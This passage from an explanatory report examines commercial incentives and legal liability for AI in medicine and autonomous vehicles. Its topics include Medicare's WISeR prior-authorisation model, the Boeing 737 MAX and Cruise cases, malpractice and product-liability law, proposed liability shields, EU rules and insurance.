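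Medicare pays these companies a percentage of the value of the requests they deny, once doctors have had a chance to resubmit them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model*. By contrast, Medicare reimburses its usual contractors for the cost of their reviews, according to the GAO, Congress's audit office. Hanson describes three safeguards in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*: a human clinician must review every denial, a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal, and poor quality scores reduce its pay.

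The appeal rule works only if people appeal. Potter reports that patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of denials in private Medicare plans in 2023 and won more than 80% of those appeals, which reversed about one denial in ten. Suppose a WISeR company earns 10% of a $2,000 request when it denies the request, and appeals overturn one in ten of its wrongful denials. The company then earns $180 on average from a wrongful denial, before any quality penalty, and nothing from an approval.

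It is unclear whether the companies have acted on this incentive. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued for the programme's records. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes the first 1,000 pages as evidence of widespread delays and denials, with reports of harm to patients. Cohen and Guariglia (2026) released over 800 more pages in October, in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*. Hanson summarises letters from this second release, in which Medicare officials criticised four of the six companies during the programme's first three months.

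| Company and state | Officials' complaint | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days when the limit was three | Accepted responsibility and said it had fixed most causes |
| Zyter, Arizona | No decision letters sent | Blamed a rushed start and technical faults |
| Virtix Health, Washington | Blank or incomplete letters and questionable patterns of denials | None released |
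| Innovaccer, Ohio | Online portal still not working after an extension | None released |

Most of this looks like poor administration. Only the letter to Virtix raises the possibility that a company was denying too much, and none of the letters shows that a patient lost necessary care. *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026) reports 5,944 denials and a wait of 83 days, but a count of denials cannot show how many were wrong. The delays are easier to establish. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that used to be completed in about two.

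Officials say advance approval can reduce fraud and contain costs, while doctors and patients call the trial "horrendous" (Tahir, 2026, *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*). Medicare cites an estimate that about a quarter of American health spending is waste. If that is even roughly right, some of the denials were surely justified.

Congress has not settled whether WISeR will continue. The GAO concluded on 12 May that WISeR counts as a formal rule, which gave opponents a faster way to seek its repeal (Georgetown CHIR, *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*). In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal. A House committee approved a ban on funding, but the bill stalled. The temporary spending law that keeps WISeR running expires on 11 December 2026, so opponents may try again. Unless Congress stops it, the programme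 is due to run until the end of 2031.

### Companies that assess their own products

Aviation has the best-documented case of pressure on people who check their own company's work. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, can delegate certification tasks to an aircraft maker's employees. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a wrong reading from one sensor.

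A 2020 report by the House transportation committee found that Boeing was under great financial pressure to compete with Airbus's A320neo. Boeing had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the 737 MAX, so it had a strong reason to present MCAS, the plane's new automated flight-control software, as a minor change. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. At least four Boeing employees authorised to act on the FAA's behalf knew about the test, but none told the agency.

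The committee also obtained an internal Boeing survey from 2016 in which 39% of responding employees with delegated authority reported undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. An international panel of aviation regulators had already found signs of such pressure in 2019.

A panel appointed by the transportation secretary was more favourable. It concluded in January 2020 that delegation was effective and that treating the MAX as an entirely new aircraft would not necessarily have made it safer. The FAA has too few engineers to do all the work itself, and Boeing's staff know the aircraft best. Congress kept delegation in a law passed that December, but required the FAA to approve the individual employees and made it an offence for managers to interfere with them.

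AI developers often have even more freedom, because they test their own products without a regulator. Epic's sepsis model did clearly worse in the University of Michigan's test than in Epic's own figures. A hospital that relied on Epic's figures would have expected too much of the model, although the gap does not prove commercial bias, since the patients differed.

### Competition to deploy first

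Cruise, owned mainly by General Motors, was competing with Waymo to offer driverless taxis. In August 2023 California allowed both companies to charge for rides across San Francisco at any hour. Cruise was expanding to other cities and aiming for $1 billion in revenue in 2025. About a week after the California decision, one of Cruise's taxis collided with a fire engine, and the company agreed to halve its San Francisco fleet while the state investigated.

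Cruise lost its permits over a crash on 2 October. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that the car misjudged a pedestrian's position and classified the crash as a side impact, so it tried to pull over while she was underneath it. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known they had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel, also hired by Cruise, investigated how the company dealt with officials. In its January 2024 report, the firm found that employees knew about the dragging when they met regulators but did not mention it. Instead, they tried to show a video, but connection problems sometimes interrupted it. The firm blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that staff had set out to deceive them. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to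 federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report and agreed to pay $500,000.

Insiders told The New York Times that Cruise's chief executive had put speed ahead of safety to beat Waymo. Neither investigation concluded that the race caused the crash, and a slower company could also have missed such an unusual sequence of events. Waymo was in the same race and has a much better record. Competition may have added to the risk, but Cruise's management clearly mattered too.

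### Interests that favour caution

Commercial interest can also raise standards. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise when it stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024, and airlines could not fly the 737 MAX in the United States for 20 months. Losses like these give companies a financial reason to be careful. But a failure damages a company's reputation only if people notice it. Air crashes are widely reported, but a patient sent home from a nursing facility too early may never learn that a program was involved.

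Insurers can push for safety when they pay for the harm. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, introduced a tougher frontal crash test. Most of the first cars tested did badly, and carmakers redesigned later models. Customers can have a similar effect. *Hospitals hesitant to adopt fully autonomous AI* (Becker's Hospital Review) describes a 2025 survey in which health system leaders considered unsupervised AI risky and preferred human oversight. The survey is weak evidence because a company that sells to hospitals released it, and the leaders' preferences may change when a cheaper product appears.

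People who resist AI have financial interests too. AI that cuts radiologists' reading, as it did in the MASAI trial, could reduce the income of anyone paid by the scan. WISeR's critics include doctors and hospitals that lose income when a company denies a procedure. Yaver strongly opposes the programme, but *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* (Yaver, 2026) sets out the argument for it, that paying doctors for each service encourages unnecessary treatment. A denial and a doctor's objection to it therefore need equal scrutiny.

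### Telling commercial pressure from honest optimism

People can deploy a bad system because they sincerely believe in it. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor, argues that the market pushes AI companies to cut corners, and cites tools for COVID-19 as an example. Developers produced hundreds of these tools within months, some in only four weeks, and reviewers found basic errors and judged none of them ready for patients. But many of the tools came from university researchers with little to sell, and hospitals were desperate for help, so haste and hope explain much of the failure even without a profit motive.

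Sharma proposes licensing AI engineers so that they have a professional duty to refuse unsafe work. Boeing's delegated employees already had a formal duty to the regulator, but many still felt pressure. A licence would probably help only if engineers could report problems without fear of losing their jobs.

Dated internal records are the most direct evidence of motive. If managers saw a bad test result and shipped the product anyway, their decision is hard to explain as optimism. The UnitedHealth documents could be informative for the same reason. Managers who honestly believed the tool worked would want to know what happened to patients after their care ended, and would change the tool if many of them got worse. If the company tracked only days of care and spending, that would suggest it put savings first.

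An experiment could isolate the effect of payment in WISeR. Medicare could send the same random sample of requests to a company paid from savings and to a contractor paid for its costs, with both using the same rules and the same AI. Independent doctors would then judge the cases on which the two disagreed, without knowing who had made each decision. Honest mistakes should include wrongful approvals as well as wrongful denials. If the company paid from savings made many more wrongful denials than the contractor, payment would be the most likely cause.

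## Liability and liability shields

When an AI system causes harm, how much a company pays depends mostly on liability law, the rules on who must compensate an injured person. Liability shields are laws, agreements or contract terms that limit or remove this duty to pay. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, as saying that in most American states the health provider is liable when an AI tool harms a patient. Anderson describes a standoff between health systems and the leading AI companies over who will control AI agents and be responsible for them.

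### Malpractice, negligence and product liability

To win a negligence case, an injured person must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused their injury. Malpractice is negligence by a professional. The court compares what the professional did with the standard of care, the conduct the law expects of a reasonably competent member of the profession. A bad result does not prove malpractice, because patients can die despite excellent care. Product liability applies to companies that make or sell defective products.

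| Claim | Whom it usually reaches | What the patient must show | Difficulty with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malpractice | The doctor, and often the hospital that employs them | Care below the professional standard | Few settled practices for using AI |
| Ordinary negligence | A hospital that chose or ran a system carelessly, and sometimes the developer | Lack of reasonable care | The patient may not know what testing took place |
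| Product liability | The developer and sellers | A defect in the product's design, manufacture or warnings | Courts may not treat software as a product |

American courts have often treated software as a service or as information, which makes product liability claims harder. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed such a claim against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed to the extent that it concerned the app's design. The parties later settled, so no higher court ruled on the point.

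Developers of medical products have another defence. In most states, a company that makes a drug or device has to warn only the doctor about the product's dangers, because the doctor is responsible for advising the patient. A developer that tells doctors when its system tends to fail may therefore defeat a patient's claim that it gave no warning, leaving the doctor as the more likely defendant.

Patients may also struggle to prove their case. According to Medical Brief, Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen has said that they may find it hard to learn how a system works, propose a reasonable alternative design, or show that the system caused the injury. The defendants may blame each other, and their contracts may already determine which of them pays.

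Courts can divide responsibility between the user and the developer. In August 2025 a Florida jury found a driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal crash in which the driver had reached for a dropped phone while using Autopilot. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, mostly in punitive damages. After the Uber crash in Arizona, prosecutors charged the safety driver. That case is closer to a moral crumple zone, in which a human operator takes the blame for an automated system's failure.

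### Following a wrong output or ignoring a right one

The American Medical Association points out that a doctor might be liable for using an AI tool or for not using it. If the doctor followed a wrong output, the patient can argue that a competent doctor would have questioned it. If the doctor rejected a correct output, the hospital's records may show that the tool displayed the right answer.

An experiment published in 2025 by Michael Bernstein and colleagues suggests that jurors would take such a record seriously. People acting as jurors read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When the case involved no AI, 56% sided with the patient. The share rose to 73% when AI had detected the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed, and was 50% when the AI had missed it too. Real jurors hear days of evidence and argue with one another, so the exact percentages may differ in real trials.

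A doctor worried about lawsuits may defer to a system with a better record than their own. But liability depends on whether the decision was reasonable when the doctor made it, so many patients harmed when a doctor wrongly overrides the system would have no valid claim. A doctor has a good defence if they rejected a recommendation because of a new blood test that the system did not have, and wrote this down, but not if they followed an output that any competent colleague would recognise as absurd.

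### Could the law require doctors to defer?

*When AIs Outperform Doctors* (Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, 2019) predicts that malpractice law will eventually require doctors to use diagnostic AI. Its argument begins with the T.J. Hooper, a tugboat that sailed into a storm in 1928 without a working radio. The owners pointed out that most tugboats did not carry one. Judge Learned Hand replied that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a useful device, and that courts must decide what care requires.

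In a later case, Hand compared the cost of a precaution with the harm it could be expected to prevent. On this test, leaving out a precaution is negligent if

cost of the precaution < reduction in the probability of harm × size of the harm

Suppose an AI check costs $5 per scan and reduces the chance of missing a cancer from 0.3% to 0.2%, and a missed cancer does $100,000 of harm. The check prevents $100 of expected harm per scan, so a hospital that refuses to pay $5 for it looks negligent.

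American courts long made an exception for doctors, who could defend themselves by showing that they had done what other doctors usually did, but by 2009 almost half the states had adopted a standard of reasonable care instead. In 1974 the Supreme Court of Washington found eye doctors negligent for not giving a cheap glaucoma test to a patient under 40, although the profession did not require it. No other court followed that decision directly, but courts came to expect X-rays for suspected fractures soon after the technology appeared. Froomkin and colleagues think AI could spread even faster, because a small clinic can send its images to a program running elsewhere without buying expensive equipment.

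Once a system became the standard of care, a doctor who overrode it and was wrong would be in a very weak legal position. Froomkin and colleagues worry that if doctors nearly always deferred, new medical records would mostly contain the system's own diagnoses, leaving developers little independent data with which to find its errors or train later systems. They would therefore define the standard of care to require a doctor's meaningful participation, though they admit that paying for both the doctor and the system could be expensive.

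Amelie Berz disputes the prediction for English law in Oxford Law Blogs' *From Optional to Obligatory*, arguing that better statistics alone do not create a duty to use or follow an AI system. An English court considers the size of the risk, the gravity of the harm, the cost of a precaution and the value of what the defendant was doing. A doctor may be unable to estimate the risk of relying on the system or not, because the patients it was tested on may differ from the doctor's own. The doctor would also have to compare the system's performance with their own, which may be well above or below the average in the published study.

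Berz thinks a duty could arise if doctors had more information. They would need to know what data the developer trained and tested a system on, and what its limits are, to have a duty to use it. They would need some way to see how the system reached a particular output to have a duty to follow it. Official guidance could also create a duty, for example guidance from NICE, which advises the NHS in England on treatments. Without such guidance, doctors have strong protection under the rule from *Bolam*, a 1957 case, that a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what they did. Courts can reject an opinion that has no logical basis, but they rarely do.

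Both arguments are predictions, and they conflict less than they seem to. Froomkin and colleagues describe a duty that arises once a system is demonstrably better than doctors, and Berz doubts that test results can demonstrate this for a particular clinic. Epic's sepsis model supports her doubt, because it did much worse at Michigan than in the company's figures. Her emphasis on explanations is less convincing. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials show that patients do better on them. Dermatologists in the CORA study often accepted a wrong answer when they thought a source supported it. A good trial, followed by a test on the hospital's own patients, would be a stronger basis for a duty than an explanation of each output.

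A legal duty can also outlast the evidence for it. Early studies suggested that electronic monitoring of babies' heartbeats during labour would halve deaths, and courts began to treat it as standard. Later research undermined those claims, but Froomkin and colleagues report that malpractice verdicts based on the monitoring continued. If a court made an AI system the standard of care after one good trial, doctors might feel unable to stop using it even if an update made it worse.

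### The Alabama heart-screening case

The Alabama Supreme Court's May 2023 judgment in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, available on Justia, shows how a contract can affect who is liable. Joshua Sampson, aged 29, went to a clinic in 2015 because his father had died of an inherited heart defect. The clinic licensed a screening programme from HeartWise. Clinic staff ran up to 31 tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise in Texas, where employees entered them into software that labelled each result normal or abnormal.

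The software labelled the measurements from Sampson's heart ultrasound as normal. According to one of the clinic's doctors, nobody interpreted the ultrasound images before Sampson died. His mother testified that a nurse practitioner told him he had a clean bill of health. About two weeks later he collapsed and died of an inherited heart condition. His widow sued HeartWise, the clinic and its two doctors, and the trial court ruled for all of them without a trial.

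| Claim | Alabama Supreme Court's decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence by HeartWise | Rejected | Interpreting tests and diagnosing patients were the clinic's job |
| Fraud by HeartWise | Sent back to the trial court | Evidence that its website helped persuade Sampson to go |
| Negligence by the clinic and doctors | Sent back to the trial court | They had never asked the judge to dismiss this claim |
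| Fraud by the clinic | Rejected | No evidence that its posters and brochures changed his decision |

The licence helped HeartWise, the developer, against the negligence claim, but the fraud claim survived. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, is therefore only partly right that the developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors.

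The court also relied on gaps in the widow's case. She had not alleged that HeartWise entered the data wrongly, used inaccurate rules in its software or designed it negligently, though the judges accepted that HeartWise was responsible for the data entry and the rules. One of her own experts, a cardiologist, blamed the clinic for giving a 29-year-old a programme designed for people in their fifties. The judgment therefore only weakly supports the idea that a developer can avoid liability for bad software by stating that doctors make the decisions. It also shows the risk of advertising a product as more complete than the contract says it is.

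### How liability affects the decision to release

Suppose delaying a product for more testing would cost its developer $20 million and prevent $50 million of expected harm to patients. A developer that had to pay for all the harm would wait, because waiting would save it $30 million. A developer that had to pay for only a fifth of the harm would avoid just $10 million in payments by waiting, so it would release the product immediately, although society would be $30 million worse off.

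In general, a developer waits if

share of the harm it pays for × harm avoided by waiting > cost of the delay

Here the break-even share is 40% (20 ÷ 50). The example assumes that the developer can estimate both figures, cares only about its average profit, and would lose nothing else from a scandal. It also assumes that courts value the harm correctly and that patients lose nothing while they wait.

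The last assumption matters most. If delay would also deprive patients of health benefits worth $35 million, waiting costs $55 million in total and avoids only $50 million of harm, so immediate release is slightly better. A developer that must pay for all the harm still waits, because the $50 million exceeds its own $20 million cost of delay. A shield that reduced its share of the harm below 40% would then help patients. But if the developer could charge patients for the full benefit, delay would cost it $55 million, and it would release immediately without a shield.

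Even without a liability shield, a developer may pay for little of the harm it causes, because few injured people sue. A study of New York hospital records from 1984 estimated that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence filed a malpractice claim. A developer's assets also limit what it can pay. A start-up worth $5 million cannot pay for $50 million of harm, so the threat of a judgment above $5 million gives it no further reason to test its system.

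### Kinds of liability shield

Shields differ in whom they protect and whom they leave for the patient to sue.

| Shield | Example | Whom a patient could still sue |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity written into a law | The proposed RISE Act | The professional who used the system |
| Protection for approved devices | *Riegel v. Medtronic* | The doctor or hospital, and the maker if it broke FDA rules |
| Federal override of state law | Proposals to Congress | Depends on the wording |
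| Contract terms | A hospital's promise to pay a vendor's losses | Everyone, but the hospital pays |
| Protection for doctors | The AMA's proposal | The developer, or a hospital that required the tool |

Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. It would protect a developer from lawsuits over errors its AI product makes when a licensed professional, such as a doctor, lawyer or engineer, uses it to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish documents that describe the model's training, testing and intended behaviour, and tell professionals about the model's known failures. The developer would lose the protection if it did not update these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new failure. The protection would not cover recklessness, deliberate misconduct or fraud. Congress has not passed the bill, which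 will lapse in January 2027 if it is not enacted by then.

The RISE Act requires disclosure but sets no minimum level of performance. A developer could disclose that its program misses 30% of tumours and still be immune. This might work well if doctors read the documents and stop buying bad products, but it would work badly for a doctor whose hospital has already bought the program and who has little time to review each output.

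Other bills would expand or limit AI developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products under federal law, let injured people sue developers over defects, and restrict contract terms that waive those rights. In Illinois, SB 3444, a 2026 bill, would protect developers of the most advanced models from liability for disasters, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage. The protection would apply only if the developer had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it.

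Most injury law in the United States is state law, which Congress can override. A 2025 budget bill would have banned states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that it considers too burdensome, and to stop states penalising developers when other people use their models unlawfully. An override limited to laws written for AI would not affect ordinary negligence claims, but a broader one could remove them.

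Federal law already shields the makers of some medical devices from some lawsuits under state law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued after a catheter burst during his heart treatment. The Supreme Court ruled that he could not sue under state law over the safety of a device that had passed premarket approval, the FDA's strictest review, unless the maker had broken federal requirements. The court noted that this review took the FDA about 1,200 hours on average, compared with about 20 hours to clear a device as equivalent to an existing one. Devices cleared by the shorter route generally do not get the same protection. Most medical AI has taken that route, so *Riegel* currently shields few AI developers.

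Liability shields are more often written into contracts than created by legislation. A vendor can limit the damages it will pay a hospital, or require the hospital to cover the vendor's losses if a patient sues (indemnification). These terms don't normally bind a patient who never agreed to them. Courts may also refuse to enforce a waiver that a patient signed, as California's Supreme Court did in 1963 when a hospital had made patients give up the right to sue for negligence. But even a term that leaves the patient's rights intact can weaken the vendor's incentive to make its system safe, because the vendor knows that the hospital will pay.

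An immunity law can also cover more than people expect. Health Law Weekly's *Alabama Supreme Court Holds State’s COVID Immunity Statute Applies to Personal-Injury Lawsuit* (2024) describes a patient who fell while leaving a hospital after an infusion for COVID-19. The court allowed the hospital to use the state's COVID immunity law as a defence against the patient's claim. A law that shielded "the use of AI in care" could similarly protect a hospital that had simply failed to monitor a patient.

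### What American doctors are asking for

In November 2026 the AMA called for state and federal laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the doctor used it as intended. It also wants laws that make AI companies carry enough liability insurance and disclose their products' limits and performance. According to Bettelheim, the AMA would hold hospitals, insurers and technology vendors responsible if they require doctors to use a particular product and it causes harm.

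The organisation had set out its reasoning in an earlier issue brief, which Vaidya (2026) reports gives doctors, developers and healthcare organisations separate responsibilities (*AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). In the brief, the organisation argues that doctors should not have to act as the safeguard against AI harming patients when so much about a system is outside their control.

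The argument for shielding doctors from liability is strong when the doctor could not have found the error. A system might recommend a plausible treatment based on an outdated diagnosis or incomplete laboratory results that the doctor cannot check. A triage program might misjudge an emergency before any doctor sees the patient. Making the doctor pay in these cases would not prevent the next error, but the developer or the hospital might be able to prevent it.

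Whether a doctor is protected depends on what "used as intended" means. If a developer intends the doctor to check every output, a doctor who approves one without reading it has not used the product as intended and should not be protected. A looser definition would give doctors one less reason to check. Developers could also write instructions that no busy doctor can follow, and then blame doctors for not following them. A law could address this by holding doctors to what a competent doctor could realistically have done in the time available.

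The AMA's proposal and the RISE Act are hard to reconcile. The AMA wants the developer to pay when a doctor uses a product properly, while the RISE Act would protect the developer because a doctor used it. If Congress adopted both, a patient injured when a careful doctor used a well-documented product might be unable to sue either the doctor or the developer.

British law on self-driving cars protects the user while still providing compensation for the victim. Under a 2018 law, the car's insurer must compensate people injured while the car is driving itself, and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how the car drives itself. A similar law for medicine could require the hospital's insurer to pay the patient first and then let it claim from the developer,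 so that the patient would not have to work out whether the hospital or the developer had made the mistake.

### Do shields help or harm?

Supporters of shields say fear of lawsuits keeps useful products out of use. The AMA has told the US government that liability worries make doctors hesitate to adopt AI. Doctors have an interest in limiting their liability, and hesitation is sensible when a tool is unproven. But there is independent evidence that liability can discourage useful work. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied medical implants after lawsuits in the early 1990s frightened the companies that supplied materials for them. Patents for implants fell by about a third compared with those for other medical devices. Congress passed a shield for the suppliers in 1998.

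Liability can also make doctors do more than patients need. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber (2019) compared American military patients who could sue over their care with those who could not. Hospitals spent about 5% less on the patients who could not sue, with no measurable harm to their health. If doctors used an AI system for every patient mainly to protect themselves in court, a liability shield could save money in the same way.

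By contrast, Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black (2022) found that preventable injuries in hospitals became more common after five states limited malpractice damages. The two malpractice studies concern human doctors in different hospitals, so neither can predict how a shield would affect an AI developer. Together with the implant study, they suggest that a shield's effect depends on how careful people would be without the threat of a lawsuit.

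The other argument for shields is that they can encourage developers to disclose test results. Developers often keep these results private, partly because a plaintiff could use them in court. If publishing its failures made a developer immune, it would have a reason to publish them. Hospitals could then compare products, and researchers could check the figures. The weakness is that immunity also removes much of the developer's financial reason to look for failures. A developer that has to disclose known failures but does not have to search for them can disclose less by testing less.

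A better exchange would also require testing. For example, a legislature could limit damages only for developers that let an independent body test the product, publish the results and report serious errors after release. The shield could cover errors the tests could not reasonably have found and leave the developer fully liable for the rest. This resembles *Riegel*, in which protection follows a demanding review. It would suit products with a narrow purpose better than general chatbots, for which there is no agreed standard of adequate testing yet.

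### The comparison with vaccines

American vaccine makers have broad protection from lawsuits, and the government compensates injured patients through a fund. Congress created the system in 1986, after lawsuits had driven several manufacturers out of the market. The fund's money comes from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease a vaccine prevents. Injured patients first apply to a special federal court and do not have to prove that anyone was careless. If their injury is on an official list and appeared within a set time, the court presumes the vaccine caused it. The fund has paid more than $5 billion. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that patients cannot sue manufacturers over a vaccine's design.

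A fund for medical AI like the one for vaccine injuries would help patients who cannot prove a defect in a complicated system, but the RISE Act does not create one. Such a fund is easier to manage for vaccines because there are few of them, the FDA reviews each one before sale, and researchers know most of their serious side effects. An AI system can fail in many ways, often by missing a disease the patient already had, so an official list of injuries would be hard to write.

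The vaccine tax also gives manufacturers no reward for making a safer product, because it is the same however many people a vaccine injures. An AI fund could base each system's charge on its safety record. If compensation averages $200,000, the charge would be $20 per use for a program that seriously harms one patient in 10,000, and $2 for one that harms one in 100,000. Charging this way would restore much of the incentive to test, but someone would have to count the harms reliably, and a new product would have no record to base the charge on.

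### The European Union's new rules

The EU is making it easier to sue developers. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 rules still cover older products. The directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless.

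Several of the directive's provisions deal with the problems that Cohen describes. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. The company can try to disprove these presumptions. A developer remains responsible for defects in updates it controls, and a hospital that substantially modifies a system can become liable as if it were the manufacturer. Contracts cannot remove an injured person's rights under the directive.

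The new rules still leave room for argument about what counts as a defect. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. IDx-DR missed about one serious case in eight in its trial, so a missed case would not by itself show that the system was defective. A court would have to decide how reliable people were entitled to expect it to be, and so choose between competing standards of "good enough". Developers also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, though member states can restrict this defence.

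The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial losses. A patient misdiagnosed by a program could use it, but a client who loses a contract dispute because of an invented citation would have to sue the lawyer or rely on a contract.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, published by the European Commission in 2022, would have helped people sue over negligence. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims against a careless hospital or doctor therefore still depend on each member state's law, although claims against the developer will follow similar rules throughout the EU.

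### Insurance

Insurance can weaken or strengthen a developer's reason to test its product. If an insurer charges every developer the same premium, a developer gains little from making its product safer. Safer products cost less to insure when the premium depends on test results and past claims.

Some insurers would rather not cover AI at all. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard policies many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions that let insurers leave generative AI out of general business liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much wider exclusion, which applies to almost any use of AI, for policies that protect company directors and professional firms.

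Malpractice insurance matters more for doctors, because general business policies usually exclude medical care. A malpractice policy that does not mention AI will probably cover a doctor who makes a bad decision with the help of AI. It is less clear that it would cover a decision software made without a doctor, so a hospital would need to check its cover before moving from supervised to autonomous use.

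Insurers are cautious partly because one fault in a widely used model can produce thousands of claims at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 clinics, and each has a 1% chance of a $1 million claim each year. The insurer expects to pay $10 million a year. If the claims are independent, it will almost never pay more than $20 million. If all the clinics use the same model and a single fault would cause all the claims, the expected cost is still $10 million, but there is a 1% chance of a $1 billion bill. An insurer can reduce this risk by covering clinics that use different models, although even models from different companies share many errors.

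The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the company Armilla began to offer cover through Lloyd's of London for losses when an AI system does worse than expected. Such a policy might pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from an initial 95% to 85%. To sell it, the insurer has to test the system and agree on a measure of success, which many buyers of AI systems never do.

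Tanner reports that Anderson regards Doctronic's malpractice policy as a possible sign that technology companies will accept a share of liability. It is a weak sign, because Utah requires companies in its scheme to have malpractice insurance or insure themselves. If other states adopted the AMA's idea of compulsory insurance, a developer could not sell its product without finding an insurer, so insurers would help decide which systems are reliable enough to use. But they would judge a system by the claims they expected to pay, so they might cover one that harmed many people if few of them sued.
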